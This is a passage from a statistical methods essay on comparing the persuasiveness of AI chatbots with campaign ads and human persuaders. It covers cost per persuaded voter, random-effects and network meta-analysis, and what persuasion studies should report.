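| Against a $15 minimum wage | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 5.3 | 8.8 |

Across the three issues, the ads moved people 1.5 points further than the chatbot, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.7. When the researchers counted supporters instead, the two were almost identical. (The paper gives the ads' lead on that measure as "0.001 percentage points", but the underlying figure is a difference of 0.001 between two shares, or 0.1 percentage points.)

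In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that seven leading newer models had overtaken campaign ads across two issues. On the immigration policy, AI raised support about 1.5 times as much as a human advocate's video did, which is a much smaller lead than fourfold.

The 2025 experiment also shows that ads vary widely in their effect. Its policy ads moved people by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the presidential ads of 2016. The policy ads argued for exactly the position that the survey then asked about, and few viewers would have seen as much about student tuition as about Donald Trump. Dividing the chatbot's effect on these policies by the effect of the presidential ads would make AI appear almost eight times as persuasive as advertising, even though the policy ads did slightly better than the chatbot.

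### Per person reached, per person assigned and per minute

All the effects so far are per person reached, meaning averages among people who watched the ad or had the conversation. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a message receives it, because the researchers pay them to take part. A campaign can't count on that. The effect per person assigned averages over everybody it tried to reach, including people who ignored it:

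effect per person assigned = effect per person reached × share reached

Like the exposure term in the persuasion rate, this assumes that the attempt has no effect on people who ignore it. Two methods can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Suppose a campaign can either show voters a 30-second ad that moves viewers by 1 point or invite them to a nine-minute conversation with the invented AI that moves participants by 9 points. Half the targeted voters watch the ad, but only one in a hundred accepts the invitation.

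| | Ad | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per person reached, in scale points | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Share of targeted voters reached | 50% | 1% |
| Effect per person assigned | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Minutes per person reached | 0.5 | 9 |
| Effect per minute | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Although the conversation is nine times as effective per person reached, the ad is more than five times as effective per person assigned. The conversation would match the ad if 5.6% of voters accepted it. The assumed 1% is higher than the rates Chen and colleagues found when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms in 2025. Their first campaign reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations, or 0.4%. In a second campaign, they offered people a dollar to chat, and 0.9% of those who saw the ad wrote at least two messages.

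The ad also has twice the effect per minute here. This measure is useful when attention limits a campaign, but the effect may not grow in proportion to time. Eighteen showings of the same ad wouldn't necessarily move someone 18 points, and the first 30 seconds of a chat might achieve almost nothing. Coppock and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of one additional ad in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, so their result doesn't show what a whole advertising campaign achieves.

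The difference between the people a message reaches and the people assigned to receive it matters even more in comparisons with field experiments. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly varied where a set of digital ads ran, then measured the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a small effect. That effect is an average over everyone who voted in the targeted precincts, many of whom may never have noticed an ad, and it is measured in election-day votes rather than answers given minutes after seeing a message.

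The usual evidence that canvassing barely works is of the same kind. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that the effects of campaign contact in general elections were close to zero across several channels. Coppock, Green and Porter quote their conclusion that "any persuasion near election day fails reliably". Nobody has shown that a chatbot's 3-point effect in a survey would last until election day, or that voters would accept an invitation to talk to it, so comparing that effect with the near-zero effects of campaign contact doesn't establish that AI persuades more than canvassing. The debater study made a fairer comparison, but it covered only typed conversations, not doorstep canvassing.

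### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) try to combine persuasion and reach in one number, the cost per persuaded voter. They estimate it at $100 for a YouTube ad and $48 to $74 for a chatbot.

| Step | YouTube ad | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in support five weeks after the survey | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share of that effect assumed to survive outside the survey | 1% | 100% |
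| Effect per person reached | 0.05 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Cost per person reached | $0.05 | $2.39 to $3.68 |
| Cost per persuaded voter | $100 | $48 to $74 |

The first row comes from an earlier experiment with 5,198 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on immigration. Chen and colleagues attribute the 5 points to the question about in-state tuition, but their appendix gives about 7 for that question. The 5 is closer to the average over three policies. Using 7 would cut every cost by more than a quarter without changing the ranking.

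For the second row, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used the 1%, reasoning that persuasion in real campaigns is often minimal and that experts tend to overestimate it. Data from Google suggested an ad price of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, but they used the higher price that practitioners reported paying in the 2024 election, about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives the $100.

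The chatbot's cost depends on how the campaign recruits people. Meta ads that offered no payment cost $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents to run the model. Offering people a dollar reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting them through Prolific cost $2.39. Dividing each by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48. The $53 figure is based on everyone who wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and requiring two messages would raise it to about $73.

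The chatbot is cheaper only because the researchers reduced the ad's effect by 99% and did not reduce the chatbot's at all. There is some reason to treat them differently, since people can look away from an ad but have to take part in a conversation. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta did, so counting the chatbot's full effect is probably too generous.

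| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube ad | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ad 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Ad 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $530 |

If ads keep more than about 2% of the effect measured in surveys, they are cheaper than the chatbot under all three ways of recruiting people to chat. At Google's prices, ads would be cheaper even if they kept only 1%, costing $5 to $16 per persuaded voter. The published figures are best read as the most favourable case for the chatbot, which is reasonable in a paper about risk. Chen and colleagues call the calculation a bounding exercise, although they also describe the ad's 0.05-point effect as their "best guess".

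The word "voter" is also too strong for the data. The researchers sometimes write of "net new votes", but they measured support for immigration policies, and a person who comes to support a policy such as cheaper tuition may still vote the same way as before.

The number of people each method could persuade matters as well as its cost. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 under the 1% assumption, or 294,000 under the experts' median.

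### Is a rough benchmark better than none?

Most readers can't tell whether 2.9 points on a candidate slider is a large effect, and knowing what an ad achieves helps them judge. When the referees Nai and Vargiu questioned the relevance of research on campaign ads, Lin and colleagues made a similar case. They replied that the research they knew on persuasive conversations dealt with prejudice and policy issues, whereas the ad experiments concerned presidential elections. Both referees came to agree that the ad research was relevant.

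Rough conversions are also good enough when the gap is large. If AI were 20 times as persuasive as ads, it would be far ahead even if the conversion were off by a factor of two. The claimed fourfold advantage doesn't have that margin. Including all voters and halving the gap between the two AIs lowers the ratio to 1.2, and a different assumption about how people use the slider then doubles that.

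In Canada and Poland, one conversation moved people by about 5 points, and this time the figure covers all voters. That is four times the average effect of American presidential ads, but the experiments didn't test any Canadian or Polish ads. If ads also work better when voters know less about the candidates, the effect of ads in those countries could be much closer to that of a conversation.

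## What happens when studies are pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven papers that compared AI with human persuaders. It found almost no difference between them (Hedges' g = 0.02). Six months later, the debater study found AI 4.1 to 8.2 scale points more persuasive than every class of human it tested. Both results can be right, because a pooled average depends heavily on which experiments go into it.

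### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The method requires one effect per experiment, in a common unit such as g, and the variance of that effect, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. For small effects, the variance is about 1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups.

Suppose a researcher pools three experiments that compare AI with a human persuader. The first is the invented experiment, in which the AI's 4-point lead corresponds to a g of 0.15.

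| People per group | g | Variance | Weight if the true effect never varies | Weight if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | −0.10 | 0.004 | 31% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 6% | 24% |

If all three experiments measured the same true effect, the best average would weight each by 1 ÷ variance, which gives 0.08. Cochran's Q tests that assumption by adding up how far the effects lie from the average:

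Q = sum of [weight × (g − average)²]

If the experiments' results differed only by chance, Q would be about 2, the number of experiments minus one. It is 13.0, so the results differ more than chance can easily explain.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to the next. Tau-squared (τ²) is the variance of those true effects, and τ is their standard deviation. With k experiments, a simple estimate is

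τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ [sum of weights − (sum of squared weights ÷ sum of weights)]

Here τ² is 0.027, so τ is 0.16. Each experiment's new weight is 1 ÷ (its variance + τ²). Adding the same number to every variance makes the weights more equal, so the smallest experiment now counts for nearly a quarter of the average. The pooled g is 0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.30.

I-squared (I²) is the share of the variation between measured effects that chance doesn't explain:

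I² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ Q

I² is 85% in this example. I² can be high even when the true effects vary little, because large experiments can detect small differences. If τ were 0.10, I² would be about 20% for experiments with 100 people each and 96% for experiments with 10,000 each.

The prediction interval is often more useful. It estimates where the true effect of another, similar experiment would fall:

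prediction interval = pooled g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled average, and t is a multiplier of about 2.2 when there are 12 effects.

### Twelve effects from seven papers

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for work available by 22 May 2025 and screened 112 records. None of the seven papers they kept reported a standardized effect, so they calculated every g from other statistics. They dropped four other papers that didn't report enough to calculate g, after emailing the authors without success.

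The seven papers provided 12 effects and 17,422 participants. The pooled g is 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and I² is 76%. If responses have a standard deviation of 27 scale points, this g equals an average AI lead of half a point, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.5.

That interval concerns only the average effect. Assuming equal groups within each experiment, the sample sizes and the I² imply a τ of about 0.10. This value also reproduces the published interval. With this τ, the prediction interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.26, or from 6 points in favour of humans to 7 in favour of AI. A new experiment could therefore find AI ahead by 4.6 points, as it was against elite debaters, without contradicting the meta-analysis.

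The weights also vary much less than the sample sizes. The largest experiment had 15 times as many people as the smallest, but by the same calculation its weight is only about twice as large.

Hölbling and colleagues also checked for publication bias. Smaller experiments tended to report different effects from larger ones, which can happen when small studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. But a second test found no sign of missing studies, and the researchers think the pattern probably reflects their small sample of studies and the large differences between them.

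### Quiz answers, attitudes and ratings of messages

| Paper's subject | AI model and format | Outcome | Effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude, chat | Share of answers matching the persuader's side | 1 | 708 |
| Political persuasion by chatbots | Claude, chat | Attitudes | 2 | 8,411 |
| Debates | GPT-4, chat | Attitudes | 2 | 600 |
| Stories about health | GPT-4, single message | Policy support, intentions | 2 | 734 |
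| Propaganda | GPT-3, single message | Agreement | 1 | 4,116 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3, single message | How effective the message seemed | 2 | 1,245 |
| Policy issues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, single message | Policy support | 2 | 1,608 |

Dividing by a standard deviation puts these outcomes in the same unit, but they still measure different things. People can judge a message effective without changing their own minds, perhaps because they already agreed with it. Hölbling and colleagues note that such judgements may overstate persuasion, so they preferred intentions or behaviour where a paper reported them.

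Mixing outcomes is reasonable if the question is whether AI tends to do better than people on whatever researchers measure. It also avoids splitting only 12 effects into groups too small to analyse. But the resulting average is hard to use. A campaign, for example, can't use it to estimate how many people a chatbot would persuade, because it includes quiz answers and ratings of vaccination messages.

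The human persuasion that AI is compared with varies as much as the outcomes do. Nearly half of the participants come from Chen and colleagues' paper, which compared a chatbot with videos, including professionally made campaign ads. This is useful evidence about chatbots and ads, but it doesn't show how AI compares with a person having the same conversation.

### Turning two results into g

The quiz shows how much a conversion can depend on the method. Quiz takers gave the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans. Treating each answer as a yes-or-no outcome gives an odds ratio of 1.39:

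ln(1.39) × 0.551 = 0.18

But each person answered ten questions, so a researcher could also calculate each person's compliance rate and compare the averages. Dividing the gap of 7.6 percentage points by the standard deviation of the rates, which is about 20 points, gives 0.38. Both calculations are defensible, but the second makes Claude's lead look twice as large.

For the GPT-4 debates with personal information, the odds ratio of 1.812 converts to 0.33 standard deviations. Comparing averages, which is simpler, gives the same result if the standard deviation is 1.08 steps on the five-point scale (27 points out of 100), since the lead was 0.36 steps. Without personal information, the odds ratio of 1.219 converts to 0.11 standard deviations.

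### A model with almost as many numbers as papers

Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the AI model, the format and the topic explained why the effects differed. None of these factors clearly did when tested alone, but the three together appeared to explain 82% of the variation between effects.

Their combined model starts from a g of 0.442 for a GPT-4 chat about health and adds or subtracts five coefficients.

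| If the experiment used | Add to g |
|---|---|
| A single message instead of a chat | −0.494 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.221 |
| Another subject instead of health | −0.271 |
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | +0.219 |
| Claude instead of GPT-4 | −0.236 |

According to these coefficients, GPT-3-era models do better against humans than GPT-4-era models by 0.219, or about 6 scale points. No experiment in the set compared the two generations directly. Only two papers used single messages about health, the vaccination paper with GPT-3 and the story paper with GPT-4. The combined model's estimate is 0.442 − 0.494 + 0.219 = 0.17 for the vaccination paper and 0.442 − 0.494 = −0.05 for the story paper, so the 0.219 is the difference between these two papers. One measured how effective people thought a message was and the other measured their own attitudes and intentions, which could explain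 the whole difference.

The starting value has a similar problem, since none of the seven papers tested a GPT-4 chat about health. Including the starting value, the model fits six numbers to seven papers, each with a different combination of AI model, format and subject. One more number would have let it match every paper's average exactly, so the 82% is not impressive. The researchers warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning that it fits these papers too closely to apply well to others. Even so, they write in their discussion that the factors may play an important role.

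The model follows the papers closely enough that readers can use it to check the conversions. For the GPT-4 debates, it gives 0.442 − 0.221 = 0.22, the average of the 0.33 and 0.11 calculated above. For the quiz, it gives 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.07, which would put Claude slightly behind the humans, although quiz takers complied with Claude more often than with the humans.

A model's prediction for a single result can be wrong, but this model leaves so little variation unexplained that a prediction a quarter of a standard deviation away from 0.18 would be hard to explain. The preprint also reports that when Hölbling and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers, which removed exactly the three Claude effects, the pooled g rose from 0.02 to 0.05, so those three effects must average slightly below zero. The researchers probably entered a value near or below zero for the quiz, either because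 they used a different comparison or because they made a mistake. Their data are public, so others can check. Using 0.18 instead would raise the pooled g only to about 0.04.

### Other pooled results

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled many more experiments (121, with 53,977 participants). They also found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. These findings are now mostly of historical interest because the paper appeared in August 2023, too early to include much research on large language models. It covered communicators such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors.

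*The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier version of the 2025 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and found a g of 0.01 and an I² of 65%. The pooled effect barely changed between versions, but the heterogeneity that the combined model left unexplained rose from 14% to 36%. This is another sign that the model's results depend on which papers are included.

In July 2026, a system of AI agents ran a meta-analysis of nearly the same question in about half an hour, for around $1.50. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system pooled 20 effects and found a g of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), with an I² of 88%. This g corresponds to an AI lead of about 4 scale points, compared with half a point in the 2025 paper.

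The difference probably reflects how the system chose and counted effects more than it reflects AI's progress. The system's question allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, so the comparison didn't have to be with a human. It also appears to have included the same three policy experiments twice, once from the published article and once from an earlier version with another title. It counted three outcomes for each of two vaccination experiments, and both compliance and accuracy for the quizzes. The 20 effects seem to come from only 11 separate groups of participants, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

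One of the three vaccination outcomes was people's attitude toward vaccination. Under Hölbling and colleagues' own rule, one might expect them to have used that outcome instead of how effective the messages seemed, unless the vaccination paper lacked the necessary statistics.

Taherinezhad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 meta-analysis, describe the two averages as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. On a 0 to 100 scale, 0.20 is 5.4 points, which is more than AI's lead over elite debaters. By this standard, averages can count as similar even when the difference between them is large enough to matter.

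Heterogeneity can be much lower when one team repeats similar experiments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* pooled 32 estimates of how much a warning reduces an AI's persuasive effect. The average reduction was 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Q was 17.7, below the 31 expected from chance alone, so there was no sign that the warnings worked better in some experiments than in others. The shift among people who got no warning was much less certain, at 8.4 points (interval 0.5 to 16.3).

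### Why the average is near zero when later gaps are not

In the debater study, AI's lead over random laypeople was 8.2 points, or about 0.30 SD, and its lead over elite debaters was about 0.17 SD. Both are much larger than the pooled g of 0.02, and the change of unit can't explain the gap. The standard deviation on a 0 to 100 scale can't exceed about 50, so 8.2 points is at least 0.16 SD, well above the top of the pooled interval.

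Combining different outcome measures doesn't explain the near-zero average either, though it may have contributed to the disagreement between papers. The results for the vaccination messages, which people judged only for effectiveness, favoured AI. By a rough calculation, leaving them out would lower the pooled g from 0.02 to about zero, and keeping only the attitude effects would give almost the same result.

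Newer models are a better explanation. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments run in late 2022, so a meta-analysis published in December 2025 included models that were already three years old. The best evidence that models have improved comes from Chen and colleagues, who found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than campaign ads, unlike the chatbot they had tested in 2025.

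How much a better model helps may depend on the format. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* measured the effects of messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans, using the same ten issues and four questions throughout, and found that increasing model size brought diminishing returns. Size isn't the same as age or quality, but the result suggests that a short message limits how much more persuasive a stronger model can be.

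Seven of the 12 pooled effects came from single messages, five of them from messages under 200 words. In the debater study, AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed. A short written message limits length in a similar way, so the format may explain much of the difference. However, a chat does not automatically favour AI. In the pooled data, chats with Claude did no better than the human persuasion they were compared with, which in most cases was a video.

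To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to have old and new models compete against the same people, in both short messages and unrestricted chats. Adding the debater study to the pool wouldn't separate them. The pooled g would rise to about 0.09 if the study's four uncoached human classes were entered as separate effects, or to about 0.04 if they were combined into one because they mostly share the same AI conversations.

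## Designs and reporting that make results comparable

The most reliable way to compare two persuaders is to test them in one experiment, with the same questions and issues, and randomly assign participants to talk with one or the other. Converting or adjusting results afterward is less reliable.

### Testing rivals together

In the invented experiment, the AI's lead over the human persuader is 4 points. Drift and regression to the mean cancel out when the two groups are compared, because on average they affect both equally.

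Using the same issue, question and participant pool for both persuaders makes the comparison fair, but these choices can still affect the size of the difference between them. If the researchers had recruited only opponents of the policy, both persuaders would probably have shifted attitudes more, and the difference might have been 6 points instead of 4.

Chen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on immigration in August 2025. They randomly assigned people to chat with one of four AI models, watch a 43-second video of a human advocate or watch an unrelated video, then asked everyone the same question. The AI models moved agreement by an average of 0.569 steps on a five-point scale and the advocate's video by 0.415, equivalent to 14.2 and 10.4 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI models' effect was therefore 1.4 times as large as the video's, close to the ratio of 1.5 for the share of supporters.

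That result covers one video and one policy. It is also per person reached, not per minute, since a chat could last up to 500 seconds.

Dropout can bias a comparison even within one experiment. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 1.6% of people assigned to a chatbot and 0.4% of those assigned to the advocate's video gave no final answer. Even if every missing person in the chatbot groups opposed the policy and every missing person in the video group supported it, AI's lead of 6.8 percentage points would shrink by less than 2 points. In the debater study, 3.5% to 5.0% of people left before the final measurement, and the rate differed between conditions in two of the four experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated AI's lead under extreme assumptions about who had left, and AI was still ahead.

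The shared setting can also favor one persuader over the other. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people pasting in AI-written text, but they note that this may have slowed human persuaders, who could otherwise have used prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or family doctor.

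### Linking two experiments through a shared message

No team can test every rival at once. The next best design repeats the same message or control condition in several experiments, so that researchers can compare each new persuader with it. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, describe how medical researchers do this. If some trials compare dietary advice from doctors and dietitians, and others compare advice from nurses and dietitians, then

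doctor's lead over nurse = doctor's lead over dietitian − nurse's lead over dietitian

Suppose the invented experiment had another group that read a fixed 200-word message, and a second team then tested a newer AI on different people, using the same policy, question, message and unrelated chat. The table gives the average final ratings.

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
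| Control (unrelated chat) | 50 | 54 |
| Shared message | 54 | 60 |
| AI persuader | 59 (older AI) | 66 (newer AI) |

There are at least three ways to calculate the newer AI's lead over the older one.

| What is compared | Calculation | Newer AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Final ratings | 66 − 59 | 7 |
| Effects relative to the control group | (66 − 54) − (59 − 50) | 3 |
| Leads over the shared message | (66 − 60) − (59 − 54) | 1 |

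The 7 is misleading because the second team's participants liked the policy more to begin with. Chaimani and colleagues warn against comparing single groups from different trials like this, because doing so loses the benefit of random assignment.

The newer AI moved people 12 points and the older one 9, but that 3-point lead is right only if both groups were equally easy to persuade. They seem not to have been, since the same message moved people 4 points in the first experiment, which tested the older AI, and 6 in the second. Subtracting the message's effect reduces the newer AI's lead to 1 point, but this assumes that an easier audience adds the same number of points to every persuader's effect. If it multiplies every effect instead, the older AI was more persuasive, because it was 2.25 times as effective as the message and the newer one only 2 times. Researchers can't tell from one shared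 message which correction is right. Using a weak message and a strong one in both experiments would help, because researchers could see whether both effects grew by the same number of points or by the same proportion.

A linked comparison is also less precise than a direct one, because it includes the uncertainty of both experiments. With 1,000 people per group and an adjustment for first ratings, each AI's lead over the message has a margin of error of about 1 point. The difference between the two leads has a margin of about 1.5 points, so the interval for the newer AI's 1-point lead runs from −0.5 to 2.5. Matching the precision of a direct test would take four times as many people, because the linked comparison needs four groups instead of two, each twice as large.

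### When the link fails

Chaimani and colleagues call the main requirement transitivity. The experiments must be similar, on average, in everything that affects the size of the effects, apart from the persuaders being compared. The shared condition must also be the same treatment in both. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other, the dietitian is no longer a valid link between them. A message about the minimum wage could stop being a valid link if the wage had risen between the two experiments. A chat with a commercial AI model is also a risky shared condition, because the company can change or withdraw the model.

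Another useful test is whether all the persuaders could have taken part in one experiment. A chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories for believers couldn't have been in the same experiment as one that argues about tuition fees with anyone, so using the same control chat in both studies doesn't make their results comparable.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper contains an accidental link of this kind, because both of its experiments included Grok 4. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced support for a higher minimum wage by 15.9 percentage points and Grok 4 by 12.7. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. Measured against the control groups, the newer Claude's effect was 0.8 points larger than the older one's. Measured against Grok 4, its lead was 2.8 points larger, with an interval from roughly −2 to 8. Neither figure reliably measures progress, because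 the task changed between experiments. The chatbots argued against the wage increase with everyone in the first experiment, but against each person's existing view in the second.

The same paper shows how much a borrowed result can depend on who took part. The researchers had meant to show some people an ad against the minimum wage, but a technical fault displayed a blank page instead, so they borrowed the ad's effect from their 2025 experiment, where it was 9.7 percentage points. Participants in that experiment were slightly older than the new participants, less likely to be women and less supportive of in-state tuition for immigrants. When the researchers gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, the estimated effect fell to 5.9 points.

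| Estimate of the ad's effect | Ad | AI | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 (0.5 to 7.3) |
| Reweighted to match the new participants | 5.9 | 13.6 | 7.7 (5.6 to 9.8) |

AI is ahead with or without the adjustment, but the adjustment doubles its lead. The adjustment may be too small or too large, because the ten characteristics the researchers compared didn't include people's initial opinion of the minimum wage. The ad's standard error also halved, which is unusual, since reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise.

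The debater study linked its experiments more carefully. Three of them used the same set of policies, the same three questions and the same type of control chat, so readers can compare canvassers and debaters from different experiments. AI's pooled 4.6-point lead over the debaters also relies partly on this link.

### What a paper should report

Researchers can make later comparisons much easier by publishing a few more numbers.

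| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Average and SD of the ratings in each group, before and after | To calculate scale points and an ordinary d, and to see whether persuasion changed the spread of opinion |
| Correlation between first and final ratings in each group | To convert a d based on change scores, and to estimate regression to the mean |
| Number of people who gave each answer, before and after | To count supporters at any cut-off, and to spot opposing camps or piles of identical answers |
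| Number in the control group who crossed the midpoint, in each direction | To subtract people who would have changed sides anyway |
| Exact wording of the question and its answer labels | To judge whether two studies asked about the same thing |
| Who was excluded or dropped out, and at what stage | To know which people the average describes |
| Individual ratings, with names and other identifying details removed | To check the results and calculate anything the paper left out |

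For a five-point question, researchers can report the first four items in one small table per group, with a row for each first answer, a column for each final answer and the number of people in each cell. Readers can calculate the averages, SDs, correlation, distribution and crossings from those 25 numbers. For a slider, researchers could group the ratings into bands of ten, though the averages and SDs would then be approximate.

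Small changes in the wording of a survey question can alter what people think they are rating. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, the survey question used the phrase "illegal immigrants", while the chatbot in their example conversation used "undocumented immigrants". Initial support might be higher in a study that used the second phrase in its survey question, which would leave fewer people to persuade.

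Published standards already cover much of this list. In *Recommended Reporting Standards for Experiments (Laboratory, Field, Survey)*, Gerber, Arceneaux and colleagues ask political scientists to report outcome averages and SDs for everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they received the treatment. They also ask for averages and SDs of measures taken before the treatment, exact question wording and a diagram showing how many people left the study at each stage. The American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) add test-retest correlations for studies that measure people repeatedly. Neither checklist covers the number of people who gave each answer or control-group crossings. Gerber and colleagues ask for a link to the data only if a public dataset exists.

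Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but studies can still publish their ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues published enough data to reproduce the debater study's results, but only 24 example conversations. They explain that transcripts often contain personal details, and that transcripts labelled with how much each person's attitude changed could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

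### What readers can do when numbers are missing

A missing SD is often recoverable. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, explains how to calculate it from a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two large groups:

SD = (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 3.92 ÷ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

When researchers analyze only the final ratings, the interval for the invented AI effect is 6.6 to 11.4. With 1,000 people per group, the formula gives an SD of 27.4, close to the true 27. When they also adjust for first ratings, the interval narrows to 8.0 to 10.0, and the formula gives 11.4. That is approximately the residual SD, so dividing the effect by it would inflate d.

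Cochrane also warns that papers sometimes confuse the SD with the standard error. In a group of 1,000 people with an SD of 27, the standard error of the average is 0.85. A reader who divided the 9-point effect by the standard error instead of the SD would get a d of more than 10.

If a paper gives no measure of uncertainty, readers can borrow an SD from similar studies, but they should try a range of values. An effect of 9 points with an SD between 20 and 35 gives a d between 0.26 and 0.45. If, because of chance, the effect could be anywhere from 8 to 10 points, the range for d widens to between 0.23 and 0.50. Choosing a high SD biases d toward zero, as Cochrane points out, even if the choice is meant to be cautious.

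A missing standard deviation (SD) doesn't affect the ratio between two persuaders' effects in the same experiment, as long as readers divide both effects by the same SD.

A missing correlation can be recovered from the SDs of the first ratings, final ratings and changes:

r = (SD before² + SD after² − SD of changes²) ÷ (2 × SD before × SD after)

For the invented experiment, this gives (27² + 27² − 12.1²) ÷ (2 × 27 × 27), or 0.9. *Extracting Pre-Post Correlations for Meta-Analyses of Repeated Measures Designs* lists other ways to get the correlation when a paper doesn't report the SD of the changes, including from t-statistics, p-values and figures.

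When none of these is available, readers again need to work with a range of possible effect sizes. A change-score d of 0.75 converts to an ordinary d of 0.34 if the correlation between the two ratings is 0.9, but to 0.62 if it is 0.66. Cochrane recommends borrowing correlations from other studies sparingly, because they depend on the question and the people, and usually fall as the time between ratings grows.

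When a paper doesn't report how many people in the control group changed sides, readers can also only estimate the message's effect as a range. Suppose a paper reports that 31% of opponents changed sides, and 5 to 25% might have done so without persuasion. The message then accounts for somewhere between 6 and 26 percentage points. Readers can't calculate missing question wording or exclusion rules, so they have to ask the researchers for them. Hölbling and colleagues found that researchers don't always supply what is missing.

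### Would one standard question be better?

Readers would need far fewer of these repairs if every study asked the same question. Mental health researchers have debated a similar proposal. In July 2020, two large funders, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust, announced that researchers studying depression and anxiety would have to use four specific measures to get funding. In *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability*, Krause, Chung and colleagues (2021) argue that inconsistent measures waste research and leave the field without a common language, although they accept that every existing measure has flaws.

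In *Prescribing measures*, Patalay and Fried objected to the requirement. They warned that imposing imperfect measures could make the field "conceptually poorer and analytically less robust", according to Mad in America's *The Dangers of Standardizing Mental Health Measures*.

The same could happen in persuasion research. A 0 to 100 agreement scale works for opinions about a policy but not for a choice of e-book. Measuring only agreement can also lead researchers to recommend the wrong strategy to campaigns that want signatures. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategy that changed attitudes most produced the fewest signatures.

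Studies can add a common question and still keep their own. Medical researchers have developed core outcome sets, which list the minimum that every trial of a condition should measure. Researchers remain free to measure other outcomes, according to the COMET Initiative's *About COMET*. AI persuasion researchers could similarly add one standard agreement question on a shared policy, and ask it after their own final questions so that it doesn't influence those answers.

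This would work best in studies of political attitudes, where it would take participants less than a minute. It would help less in a shopping experiment, because a chatbot that recommends books is unlikely to change anyone's view of the minimum wage. Shopping studies would benefit more from a shared catalogue and a shared neutral chatbot.
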